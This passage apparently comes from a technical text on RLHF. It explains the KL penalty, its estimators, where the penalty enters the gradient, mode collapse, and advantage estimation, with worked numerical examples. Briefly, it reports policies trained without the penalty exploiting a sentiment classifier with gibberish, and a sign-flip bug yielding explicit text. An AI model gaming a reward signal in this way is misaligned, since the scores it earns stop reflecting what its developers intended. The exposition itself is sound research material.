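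The comma and "he" receive small bonuses because the policy now gives them less probability than the reference model does. Several competing formulas estimate the KL divergence from sampled log ratios like these, and the next section covers them.

Applying the penalty to each token separately also reduces noise. PPO computes a token's return from the rewards at that token and after it, so the log ratio of the earlier comma doesn't affect the return for "would". If the whole penalty were applied at the end, every token's return would include the log ratios of the tokens before it, and the critic would have to learn to subtract them.

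Both log-probabilities must come from the distribution that the program samples from. Ziegler and colleagues sampled at a temperature below 1, which means dividing the network's raw outputs by a number such as 0.7 to favour likely tokens. They used this sharpened model as the reference. When Huang and colleagues left out the division in an informal test, the KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

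### Entropy bonuses, clipping and forward KL

Several other techniques also restrain a policy, and it is easy to credit them with the work of the KL penalty.

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. Entropy, H(π), is the average of −log π over the policy's own samples, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows how it relates to the penalty:

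−KL(π, π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π log π_ref.

The KL penalty thus contains an entropy bonus plus a second term that rewards text with high probability under the reference model. With the entropy bonus alone, the optimum is proportional to exp(r/η), where η is the size of the bonus, and does not depend on π_ref. In the example at η = 1, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. Losing π_ref matters more for real text than for three responses, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^113 strings of 24 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense, and under the entropy bonus alone a nonsense string is as probable as a sentence with the same score.

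Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy on the review classifier with no KL penalty and printed two samples for each of three prompts. All six are the same string, which begins "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Samples from a second policy, trained with an entropy bonus that targeted 30 nats, differ from one another but are also gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly" scattered among fragments of words. Both policies scored about +8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability from the classifier that the text was positive. The entropy bonus made the samples more varied, but only a penalty for moving away from the reference model could have kept them in English.

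The policies in these experiments were trained with PPO, but its clipping did not help either. Clipping does not change which policy is optimal, so with β = 0 the policy moves toward the same gibberish in smaller steps.

Forward KL, or KL(π_ref, π), swaps the roles of the two models in the usual penalty, which is often called reverse KL. It grows when the policy stops writing things that the reference model writes. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive its optimum:

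π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example at β = 0.25, A, B and C get about 0.06, 0.03 and 0.91. The usual penalty at the same β leaves A with less than one chance in 10,000. Forward KL therefore gives up unwanted responses far more slowly, and it is a different objective with a different solution, so results about one do not automatically carry over to the other.

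### Fluent text of the worst kind

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is valid, and it is part of the task in the style experiments. Labellers in those experiments judged only sentiment or descriptiveness, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

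None of these makes the text good, as the sign-flip bug demonstrated: the policy's explicit text was still fluent English. The account in the paper is puzzling, because a reversed KL penalty would pay the policy to drift into gibberish. The likeliest explanation is that the bug reversed the total reward, penalty included, and then reversed the penalty a second time. The policy would then have been maximising −r − β KL(π, π_ref), whose optimum is

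π_ref(y|x) exp(−r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

In the example at β = 1, this gives A 88%, B 12% and C 0.3%. π_ref is still a factor, so the text remains as natural as before, but the reweighting now favours the worst responses. The penalty depends only on how far the policy moves from the reference model, regardless of whether its responses get better or worse.

The KL penalty offers some protection if the reference model rarely writes harmful text, but the penalty is limited. If a policy always writes something the reference model writes once in a million times, its KL divergence from the reference model is 13.8 nats. At β = 0.1 that takes 1.4 points off the score, which a large enough reward will outweigh. The reference model must also have been able to write sexually explicit text before the bug, since reweighting cannot produce a response that had zero probability. A later section discusses whether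 the penalty also protects against mistakes in the reward model.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the KL penalty both restrains training and changes the kind of problem that training solves.

1. A language model is a probability distribution over texts, and people want more from it than its single best output.
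2. Expected score places no value on variety. Moving probability from a lower-scoring response to a higher-scoring one always raises the average, so the optimum without a penalty is the highest-scoring response every time, or some mixture of responses that tie for the highest score.
3. Better exploration or a better reward model would not change this. Even if the top response really is the best one, nobody wants a model that can write nothing else.
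4. A score can serve as evidence. Suppose r(y) is the log of the probability that text y is acceptable, for instance that it is inoffensive. If π_ref is the prior, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a text, given that it is acceptable, as π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) / Z.
5. This posterior is π\* at β = 1, and other values of β only rescale r. Since J equals a constant minus β KL(π, π\*), training with the penalty fits the policy to the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference: approximating a distribution that is hard to sample from with one that is easy to sample from.

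In the example, subtracting 3 from every score makes the highest score 0, so that exp(r) can be a probability. The chances that A, B and C are acceptable are then 5%, 14% and 100%. Multiplying these by the priors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rescaling to sum to 1 gives 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42, the same as the optimum at β = 1.

This reading is useful in practice because it separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. A program could sample from the same posterior without training, by drawing responses from the reference model and keeping each one with probability exp(r − 3). In the example it would keep about 12% of them. For long responses and a small β it would keep almost none, which is a good reason to train a policy instead. Korbak and colleagues point out that filtering a model's outputs and fine-tuning it are therefore two ways to approximate the same kind of target, and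 that either can fail because of a bad target or a poor approximation.

They also conclude that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Their evidence is that reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a KL divergence to a target and is not reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. This shows that the target can be reached without reinforcement learning, but not that the older description is wrong. The two objectives differ only by a constant and a factor, so a policy trained on either would follow the same gradient.

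The premises hold less well for tasks such as translation or summarisation, where one might want only the best output. Korbak and colleagues reply that a full distribution can still represent uncertainty, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor. The fourth premise is harder to defend for RLHF. Only differences between Bradley-Terry scores have meaning, so a score is not the log-probability that a response is acceptable. A small β also counts the same evidence many times. At β = 0.05, the posterior is what Bayes' rule would give after 20 independent observations, each as strong as the score, although there has been only one. Nothing in Bayes' rule justifies choosing 20, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

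They also note that their account had not explained why, in earlier RLHF experiments at Anthropic, the expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The closed-form optimum partly explains this. If scores under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the optimum at coefficient β has gained s²/β in average score at a KL of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s√(2 KL). This applies exactly only to a policy that is optimal for some β, which a policy in training need not be.

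### Mode collapse under the penalty

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with keeping a model's outputs diverse. GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) start from the same formula but argue that the policy that maximises the penalised objective often has very little diversity. They study mode collapse, in which a policy that could give many good responses settles on one or a narrow group of them.

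The usual explanation for mode collapse is the direction of the KL divergence. Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering. If one fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two humps, minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one hump, and minimising forward KL stretches it over both. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) still gives this explanation for the collapse of reasoning models. GX-Chen and colleagues object that the contrast depends on fitting a curve that cannot match the target. A sufficiently flexible model can match both humps, so minimising either divergence gives the same distribution, which has more than one hump only if π\* does.

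Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z and answers that question:

log[π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

If the reference model gives two responses the same probability, their relative probability under the optimal policy depends only on β and the difference between their scores. At β = 0.001, which is common in training on verifiable rewards, a difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring response about 10^43 times more likely. Two answers that a person would call equally good will rarely have scores close enough for the optimal policy to keep producing both.

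If two responses have equal scores, as correct answers to a mathematics problem do, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the optimal policy as under the reference model. If the reference model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. This holds for any value of β, so reducing the penalty does not make the rarer solution more likely relative to the other.

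When one response has the higher reward and the other is more likely under the reference policy, β determines which one the optimal policy favours. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a small artificial problem with two good regions, with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, respectively. The formula predicts that the regions are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 = 0.132. As predicted, the trained policy gave more probability to the lower-reward region at β = 0.15 and to the higher-reward region at β = 0.10.

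*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that π\* gives every response some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. That conclusion holds only under a very weak definition of diversity. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, A still has a probability of 0.00009, so a user would almost never see it.

The remedy from GX-Chen and colleagues, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the scores so that the optimum treats all good responses alike. One chooses a threshold τ for a good response. Among the good responses in a batch, the one most likely under the reference model becomes the anchor, z. Every good response y then receives a new score,

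r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)],

and all other scores stay the same. The bonus for being rare exactly cancels the reference model's preference, so all good responses end up equally likely. With a threshold of 1 in the example, B is the anchor. At β = 0.25 the new score for C is 1 + 0.25 × log 5 = 1.40, and the optimum becomes 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. This has a cost. C was better than B by 2 points, and MARA deliberately ignores the difference. Whether that is acceptable depends on how far one trusts the scores above the threshold.

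GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA in three settings. In the simplest, a 3-billion-parameter model had to output either 1 or 2 in a given format and earned a reward of 1 for either. With ordinary training, across several values of β and random seeds, all but one run came to produce only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

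This is the clearest result in the paper, but it doesn't quite fit the theory. With equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it would still write both. Most runs instead settled on 1, which the starting model wrote more often, and the rest settled on 2. Neither outcome is optimal for this objective, so something in training must have pushed these runs beyond the optimum.

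Later work offers possible explanations. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, analyses a simplified model of training with no KL term. In that model, the correct answer with the highest initial probability ends up with all the probability, even though other correct answers earn the same reward. A KL penalty with a β of 0.001 does very little to oppose that tendency. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, so that rare successes count for more.

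*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restores part of the textbook explanation. A real network may be unable to represent π\* exactly, so training has to settle on a nearby policy. Suppose the network can either give varied answers, 99% of them correct, or repeat one answer and be correct 99.9% of the time, with a KL divergence 3 nats higher. Repeating raises the expected reward by 0.009 and the penalty by 3β, so it scores worse than variety at β = 0.01 but better at β = 0.001. A small β can therefore cause collapse even when π\* is diverse.

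The other two experiments with MARA are less striking. A 1.7-billion-parameter chat model trained with a learned reward model gave these results on creative prompts:

| Training | Score from a second reward model | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, a similar method without a critic | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
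| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the scores and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers. Ordinary training hardly reduced the number of distinct answers, so there was little collapse to repair. The gain in variety from MARA with reverse KL is well within the noise. The forward-KL version did better on both scores and distinct answers. Every trained model was less diverse than the untrained one on a measure of difference in meaning. In a drug-design test that counts the different high-scoring molecules a model finds on a fixed budget, MARA found 4% to 12% more than a leading method, with about the same structural variety.

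The disagreement with Korbak and colleagues is therefore mostly about the size of β. Both sides use the same π\*, which preserves much of the reference model's variety at a moderate β. As β approaches zero, π\* approaches the reference model's distribution restricted to the top-scoring responses. If only one response has the top score, this limit is the degenerate policy that Korbak and colleagues wanted the penalty to prevent.

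## Estimating the penalty from sampled tokens

The KL penalty is an average over every response the policy could write. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, there are more than 10^5,000 possible responses, so no program can compute the penalty exactly. Training code instead estimates it from the few responses it has sampled. The estimate can hold the policy near the reference model, have no effect on average, or push the policy away from the reference model, depending on the formula and where the code uses it.

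Most code estimates the KL penalty using only the probabilities that the two models give to the sampled token. A program could instead compute the divergence at each position exactly by summing π log(π/π_ref) over the whole vocabulary, but it would need the full set of probabilities from both models at every token, which takes a lot of memory. The result for a whole response would still be an estimate, because the KL divergence for a response is the expected sum of these per-token divergences, and the program must sample the text that comes before each position.

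### Three formulas for one number

Write q for π_ref/π on the sampled token. In a 2020 blog post, John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, compared three estimates of the KL divergence:

k1 = −log q

k2 = (log q)²/2

k3 = q − 1 − log q

k1 is the ordinary log ratio, which averages to the KL divergence but can be negative on a single token. k2 is never negative and comes close to the right average when the two models are similar. k3 adds q − 1 to k1. Over the policy's own samples q averages 1, because Σ π × (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1, so the extra term leaves the average alone. It does cancel noise, since q − 1 is high when −log q is low. k3 is never negative either.

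With the same two-token vocabulary, if the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the reference model gives each 0.5, the true KL is 0.368 nats.

| | Value on "yes" | Value on "no" | Average | Standard deviation of one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.66 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.34 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.67 |

An estimate is unbiased if its average equals the true value. k1 and k3 are unbiased here, and k2 is 23% too low.

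k3, which people usually choose for its low noise, is less noisy than k1 only near the reference model, so the table does not show this advantage. If the policy's probabilities have moved only to 0.6 and 0.4, the true KL is 0.020 nats. One sample of k1 then has a standard deviation of 0.199, ten times the quantity it estimates, while k3 has 0.005. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the KL takes about 9,700 samples with k1 and 8 with k3. At 0.9 and 0.1, it takes about 320 and 335. At 0.99 and 0.01, k3 is ten times as noisy as k1, because q is 50 on the rare token and k3 includes q itself as well as its logarithm.

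### Reward placement and loss placement

The value of the penalty is useful for monitoring a run, but only its gradient changes the policy. An unbiased value does not guarantee an unbiased gradient. The policy's weights affect the average of an estimate K in two ways, by changing K on a given token and by changing which tokens the policy samples. The product rule gives one term for each:

∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[K ∇log π].

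PPO-style RLHF computes the estimate K, treats it as a constant, and subtracts βK from the token's reward. The policy gradient then multiplies this penalty by ∇log π, which gives the term on the right. GRPO popularised adding βK to the loss instead and differentiating it. Automatic differentiation cannot pass through the sampling step, so this gives only E[∇K].

The logit of "yes" is the network's raw output for that token before conversion to a probability. In the example, the gradient of log π with respect to this logit is 0.1 when the policy writes "yes" and −0.9 when it writes "no". The true KL gradient is 0.198, which is positive, so reducing the penalty lowers the logit and moves the probability of "yes" back toward 0.5.

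| | In the loss | In the reward | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| k2 | 0.198 | −0.101 | 0.097 |
| k3 | 0.400 | −0.202 | 0.198 |

With k1 in the loss, the gradient for each token is ∇log π, because π_ref is a constant and drops out. The average over sampled tokens is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The reference model therefore has no influence, whatever the value of β, and the term only adds noise.

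k2 has the wrong value but the right gradient. Differentiating it gives the log ratio times ∇log π, which is exactly what k1 gives in the reward.

k3 in the loss has the gradient of forward KL, KL(π_ref, π). In this example that is the difference between the two models' probabilities of "yes", 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. It points the right way but is twice as strong as the true gradient.

k3 in the reward has the wrong sign. It charges 2.39 for "no" and only 0.14 for "yes", so it discourages the token that the policy already writes too rarely. k1 does the opposite and pays a bonus of 1.61 for "no". The error depends on where the policy is. At 0.6 and 0.4, k3 in the reward gives −0.003 against a true 0.097, which amounts to no restraint. If the policy is at 0.5 and 0.5 and the reference model at 0.9 and 0.1, the direction is right but the strength is about a quarter of what it should be. Reinforcement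 learning usually makes a policy more concentrated than its reference model, and that is the harmful case.

### The pitfalls in published code

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, drew attention to these gradients, pointing to open-source projects, including Hugging Face's training library, and to the published pseudocode for GRPO. They call KL(π_ref, π) "reverse KL", while most RLHF papers call it forward KL.

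They regard k3's restraining effect in the loss as an accident, because it comes entirely from a term added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by a constant λ gives the estimate −log q + λ(q − 1), whose average is the true KL for any λ. But its gradient in the loss is λ times the forward-KL gradient, so changing λ would change the strength of the penalty. In the example, λ = 0.5 would give 0.2 and λ = 2 would give 0.8.

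Tang and Munos checked this on a problem with 100 possible actions, where they could calculate the right answer. When they tried only to reduce the KL divergence, the divergence grew with k1 in the loss, because random updates made the policy drift. With k3 in the loss it fell, but more slowly than with the correct gradient. When they added a reward, k3 in the loss led to the forward-KL optimum instead of the intended one.

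The practical effect depends on how far the policy moves from the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a reward for the right answer. At β = 0.001, putting k1 in the loss led to the most KL for the same reward, as expected with no penalty in force. Putting k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at any given KL as using the correct per-token gradient. Tang and Munos suggest that this is because forward and reverse KL are nearly the same so close to the reference model. The example is consistent with this, since the two gradients at 0.6 and 0.4 are 0.100 and 0.097.

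To test a case where the KL divergence is large, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, using the larger model as π_ref and no reward. The correct per-token gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, while using k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly.

### What a token costs later

Even the correct per-token gradient is incomplete for text, because each token affects everything the policy writes after it, including how far the policy diverges from the reference model on later tokens.

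Suppose a response has two tokens. On the first, the policy and the reference model both give "yes" and "no" probability 0.5. After "yes" they still agree. After "no" the policy's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference model's are still 0.5 and 0.5. The KL for the whole response is 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.184 nats. The policy can reduce it by choosing "no" less often as the first token, and the true gradient with respect to the first token's logit for "no" is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.092. A penalty in the loss compares the two models at each position separately, so its gradient at the first token, where they agree, is zero.

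The full gradient multiplies each token's ∇log π by the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end of the response. PPO with k1 in the reward produces this sum through each token's return.

In the imitation experiment, accounting for later tokens reduced the KL faster than the best per-token method. Reducing noise, either by dropping the earlier log ratios or by subtracting the average from the other responses in the batch, made it faster still. Tang and Munos also observe that the gradient of k3 in the loss, summed over a response, is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. Each token has a forward-KL gradient, but the text before it comes from the policy, and forward KL for whole responses would need text from the reference model.

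### Four combinations in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested whether these differences affect the finished model. They tried k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss, and first measured the gradients on short binary sequences, where the exact gradient can be computed. Only k1 in the reward was unbiased, and k3 in the reward had the largest bias.

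They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The reward came from checking the final answer. They used RLOO with five responses per prompt, comparing each response's reward with the average of the other four. All the samples came from the current policy, and β was 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

k3 in the reward caused a partial or complete collapse in both models at every β. k1 in the loss made Llama unstable at every β except 0.1. It made Qwen unstable at β = 1 but not at 0.05, and the paper contradicts itself about 0.1. In the stable runs the result was similar to training without a penalty, as the zero average gradient implies. Shah and colleagues suggest that the noise from this term caused the instability in the others.

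k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss were both stable, and k1 in the reward scored higher. The researchers tested the trained models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. At β = 0.05, the average relative gains of k1 in the reward over k3 in the loss were:

| Model | Mathematics | Physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
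| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

The gain was larger outside mathematics for Qwen but larger in mathematics for Llama, so results from these two models are not enough to conclude that a correct gradient helps generalisation in particular.

Shah and colleagues also tested whether the problem comes from the gradient or from the estimator's formula. They trained Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with the same estimate, either k1 or k3, in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient correct in either case. Both versions beat k3 in the loss alone. Using k3 in both places gave the best scores outside mathematics, although training had failed with k3 in the reward alone. This is good evidence that the missing half of the gradient causes the problem.

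The size of the gain from k1 in the reward is less certain because Shah and colleagues compared the methods at the same β, not at the same KL. The same β can restrain the policy by different amounts, as the gradients of 0.198 and 0.400 show. Lower values of β gave higher scores with both methods, so k3 in the loss may have done worse partly because it restrained the policy more. In Qwen's checkpoints, forward KL did stay lower with k3 in the loss, but k3 directly reduces forward KL, so this could happen whatever the strength of the penalty. Entropy was lower with k1 in the reward. The researchers say neither forward KL nor entropy explains the difference in scores.

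The same ranking of stable and unstable methods appeared on a different task, in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 learned to predict the inputs or outputs of short programs, with β = 0.1. Using k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward tended to hurt performance, and training with no penalty worked best.

The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where some machines keep generating responses while others update the policy. This saves time, but the responses come from a policy several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, with β = 0.005. Training was unstable with no penalty, with k1 in the loss and with k3 in the reward, but stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at an asynchrony level of 10, and k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the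 loss on every test. None of the four combinations has an unbiased gradient on old samples, so theory does not predict this result. Shah and colleagues note that periodically resetting the reference model can also close the gap between training with and without a penalty.

### Correcting for an older policy

Old samples are common even without asynchronous training, because the first gradient step on each batch makes the remaining samples old. PPO's ratio w = π/π_old adjusts the reward part of the objective for this, but it doesn't adjust the standard GRPO penalty, which is a separate term.

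*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on DeepSeek's open model, multiplies k3 by w in the loss. A token that the current policy produces half as often as the old policy then counts half as much, which makes the average value correct again at that position.

The multiplication also corrects the gradient. Because w depends on the current policy, differentiating w × k3 gives two terms:

∇(w k3) = w k3 ∇log π + w (1 − q) ∇log π = w (−log q) ∇log π.

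These are the reward term and the loss term from the product rule, each with weight w. On fresh samples w equals 1, but its gradient is nonzero, so the correction still matters. In the two-token example, the correction changes 0.400 to 0.400 − 0.202 = 0.198.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives instability as the main reason for the correction. Suppose the old policy gave a token probability 0.1, the reference model gives it 0.5, and the current policy has cut it to 0.001. Then q = 500, and uncorrected k3 multiplies ∇log π by 1 − 500 = −499, which produces a very large update to raise the token's probability. With the correction, w is 0.01 and the multiplier is −0.01 × log 500 = −0.06. *DeepSeek-V3.2* argues that the very large updates are noisy and accumulate, eventually degrading later samples. Where it introduces the correction, the paper reports no run without it, so the evidence for a practical benefit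 is thin.

The correction covers only the current token. It does not account for the old policy having generated the preceding text, and it does not include the penalty from later tokens. Correcting a whole response would require multiplying the ratios of all its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, that product is about 21,000, and a few responses would dominate the batch.

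### Proposals from 2026

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, describe a device from the open-source training library verl that combines k3's value with k2's gradient. The code computes

k2 − [k2] + [k3],

where square brackets mark a number that the program treats as a constant. The two k2 terms cancel in value, leaving k3, while only the unbracketed k2 has a gradient. In the example the code reports a KL of 0.368 and applies a gradient of 0.198. This solves the per-token problem on fresh samples, but it still omits later tokens.

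Top-k KL, which Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, propose, uses more than the sampled token. At each position it works as follows for the usual penalty:

1. The program takes the k tokens that the policy rates most likely, for instance 32 out of a vocabulary of 130,000 or more.
2. It adds up π log(π/π_ref) exactly over those tokens.
3. It samples one token from the rest of the vocabulary and weights its log ratio by the total probability of the rest.
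4. It adds a correction whose value is always zero but whose gradient is not. Without it, the penalty would also push probability from the top tokens to the others.

The estimator is unbiased in both value and gradient for any k, and it stores k numbers per position instead of one for every token in the vocabulary. The forward-KL version takes its top tokens from the reference model.

Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine and tested it on seven datasets. The reference model was always a moving average of the policy. Accuracy averaged 34.8% with sampled k3 in the loss and 42.3% with top-k forward KL. Both have forward-KL gradients, so the gain probably comes from using many tokens at each position. Accuracy was still 42.2% when they dropped the sampled token in step 3. Top-k reverse KL reached only 36.4%, but rose to 42.5% when they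 added a push toward less likely tokens, which works like an entropy bonus. In this experiment, keeping the policy varied mattered more than having the gradient of the intended KL.

### Why the recommendations conflict

Zhang and Ba recommend a per-token penalty in the loss for reasoning models, whereas Shah and colleagues recommend k1 in the reward. Both derivations are correct, but they lead to different recommendations because they start from different objectives.

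| Source | KL it aims to penalise | Samples it assumes | Recommended form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Munos | Whole response | Current policy | Log ratios summed from each token to the end |
| Shah and colleagues | Whole response | Current policy, with tests on older ones | k1 in the reward |
| Yao and colleagues | Whole response, with GRPO's rescaled rewards | Current policy | k1 summed to the end, added after rescaling |
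| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Each token | Older policy | k3 × w in the loss |
| Zhang and Ba | Each token | Current policy, or older with a correction | Top-k KL in the loss |

Only the whole-response KL belongs to the objective whose optimum is π_ref exp(r/β)/Z. Zhang and Ba accept this but argue against penalising it when responses are long, because the penalty on the first token of a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would include the log ratios of all later tokens, most of which have little to do with the first. Their main evidence is that WARP, a method with a whole-response penalty and a moving reference model, averaged 10.6% on the search task, against 31.2% for ordinary GRPO. WARP is a separate published method, so the two differ in more than the penalty. Responses in Shah and colleagues' on-policy MATH experiments were at most 1,024 tokens long, and the whole-response penalty may simply be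 less noisy at that length.

Yao and colleagues put the KL penalty in the reward while training three Qwen3 models with GRPO, and all three runs collapsed. The likely reason is that GRPO, after subtracting the average reward for a prompt, also divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four responses are all correct and earn 1 each, with log ratios of 2, 4, 6 and 8 nats. Without the penalty, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. With β = 0.001, the rewards become 0.998, 0.996, 0.994 and 0.992. Dividing by their standard deviation produces advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, as large as those for a real difference between right and wrong answers. The advantages would be the same with β = 0.1, so β no longer sets the strength of the penalty on such prompts. Neither RLOO nor Dr. GRPO, the variant that Shah and colleagues used for asynchronous training, divides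 by the standard deviation, which would explain why k1 in the reward worked for them.

Yao and colleagues address this by computing GRPO's advantages from the correctness reward alone, then subtracting from each token's advantage β times the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end of the response. They measured the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts was correct. On a 30-billion-parameter model, their method beat k3-style penalties in the loss on all six mathematics benchmarks, including 45.2% against 22.0% on the AIME 2025 competition. On a 4-billion-parameter model, putting the penalty in the loss did better on four of the six, including 50.9% against 42.2% on AIME 2025. Although accounting for later tokens gives the gradient of the stated objective, it does not reliably produce a better model.

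## The value head: predicting the reward still to come

PPO raises the probability of a token that led to more reward than expected, so it needs a prediction of reward at every token. The value head is a linear layer that turns the transformer's vector at a token into one number, V, which estimates the average reward the policy will collect from that point to the end of the response. The critic is the whole network that computes V, whether or not it shares layers with the policy.

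The value head has the same shape as the reward head and also outputs a number at every token, but the two heads are trained differently and their outputs mean different things.

| | Reward head | Value head |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | How good people would find a finished response | What the current policy will still earn |
| Numbers the program uses | The one at the last token | The ones at every token |
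| KL penalty | Left out | Included |
| Training data | Human comparisons | The policy's own responses and their rewards |
| During reinforcement learning | Normally frozen | Updated on every batch |

The critic needs constant retraining because the correct prediction depends on the policy. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, and the policy correctly completes a particular partial proof three times in ten. Ignoring the KL penalty, the value of that partial proof is 0.3. If training raises the success rate to six in ten, the value rises to 0.6, even though the score of any given finished proof stays the same.

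### From predictions to advantages

Write V_t for the critic's prediction just before token t, and r_t for that token's reward, which is its share of the KL penalty plus, at the last token, the score. Once the policy has written the token, the program knows r_t and has a new prediction, V_(t+1). The temporal-difference error measures how far the outlook has changed:

δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t.

No reward remains after the last token, so the next value is 0. Choosing a token fully determines the next state, so with a perfect critic δ_t would equal the advantage.

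A real critic's predictions contain errors. One way to rely on them less is to count more of the actual rewards before using a prediction. Over two tokens, the estimate is r_t + r_(t+1) + V_(t+2) − V_t, which equals δ_t + δ_(t+1) because V_(t+1) cancels. Continuing to the end of the response gives the sum of the remaining rewards minus V_t.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) averages all these estimates. It gives the one-token estimate a weight of 1 − λ and multiplies the weight by λ for each further token, where λ is a number from 0 to 1. Every estimate contains δ_t, so its total weight is 1. All but the one-token estimate contain δ_(t+1), so its total weight is λ. The average is therefore

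A_t = δ_t + λ δ_(t+1) + λ² δ_(t+2) + …

A program computes this from the last token backwards, using A_t = δ_t + λ A_(t+1).

The response ", he would" has three tokens, whose rewards came from the KL penalty and a score of 0.4. Suppose the critic predicted 0.30, 0.32 and 0.35 before the first, second and third tokens, respectively.

| Token | Reward | V | δ, or A at λ = 0 | A at λ = 0.95 | A at λ = 1 |
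|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | 0.050 | 0.30 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.061 |
| he | 0.006 | 0.32 | 0.036 | −0.007 | −0.009 |
| would | 0.305 | 0.35 | −0.045 | −0.045 | −0.045 |

The last token received a reward of 0.305, and the critic had predicted 0.35, so its advantage is −0.045 for every λ. At λ = 1, the comma's advantage is the total reward of 0.361 minus the initial prediction of 0.30. The advantage of "he" changes sign as λ increases. The critic's prediction rose from 0.32 to 0.35 after "he", so at λ = 0 the update makes the word more likely. But the remaining reward was less than 0.35, so at λ = 0.95 or 1 the update makes "he" slightly less likely.

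### What λ trades

With a low λ, the advantage estimate relies on the critic's later predictions. Suppose the critic overestimates the value by 0.1 everywhere after a certain token. At λ = 0, that token's advantage is 0.1 too high, and more samples will not correct it. At λ = 0.95, the error is still almost 0.1 if a hundred or more tokens remain. At λ = 1, the later predictions cancel and the error disappears. The advantage still includes the prediction made just before the token, but that prediction does not depend on which token the policy chose, so an error in it adds noise to the policy gradient without biasing it.

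A high λ makes advantages noisier, because each one then includes the randomness of every later token. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, write the variance of an advantage as a weighted sum over the temporal-difference errors. If these errors are uncorrelated and equally noisy, an advantage with 1,000 tokens to go has 1,000 times the variance of a single error at λ = 1, but only about 10 times at λ = 0.95. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models.

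### Training the critic

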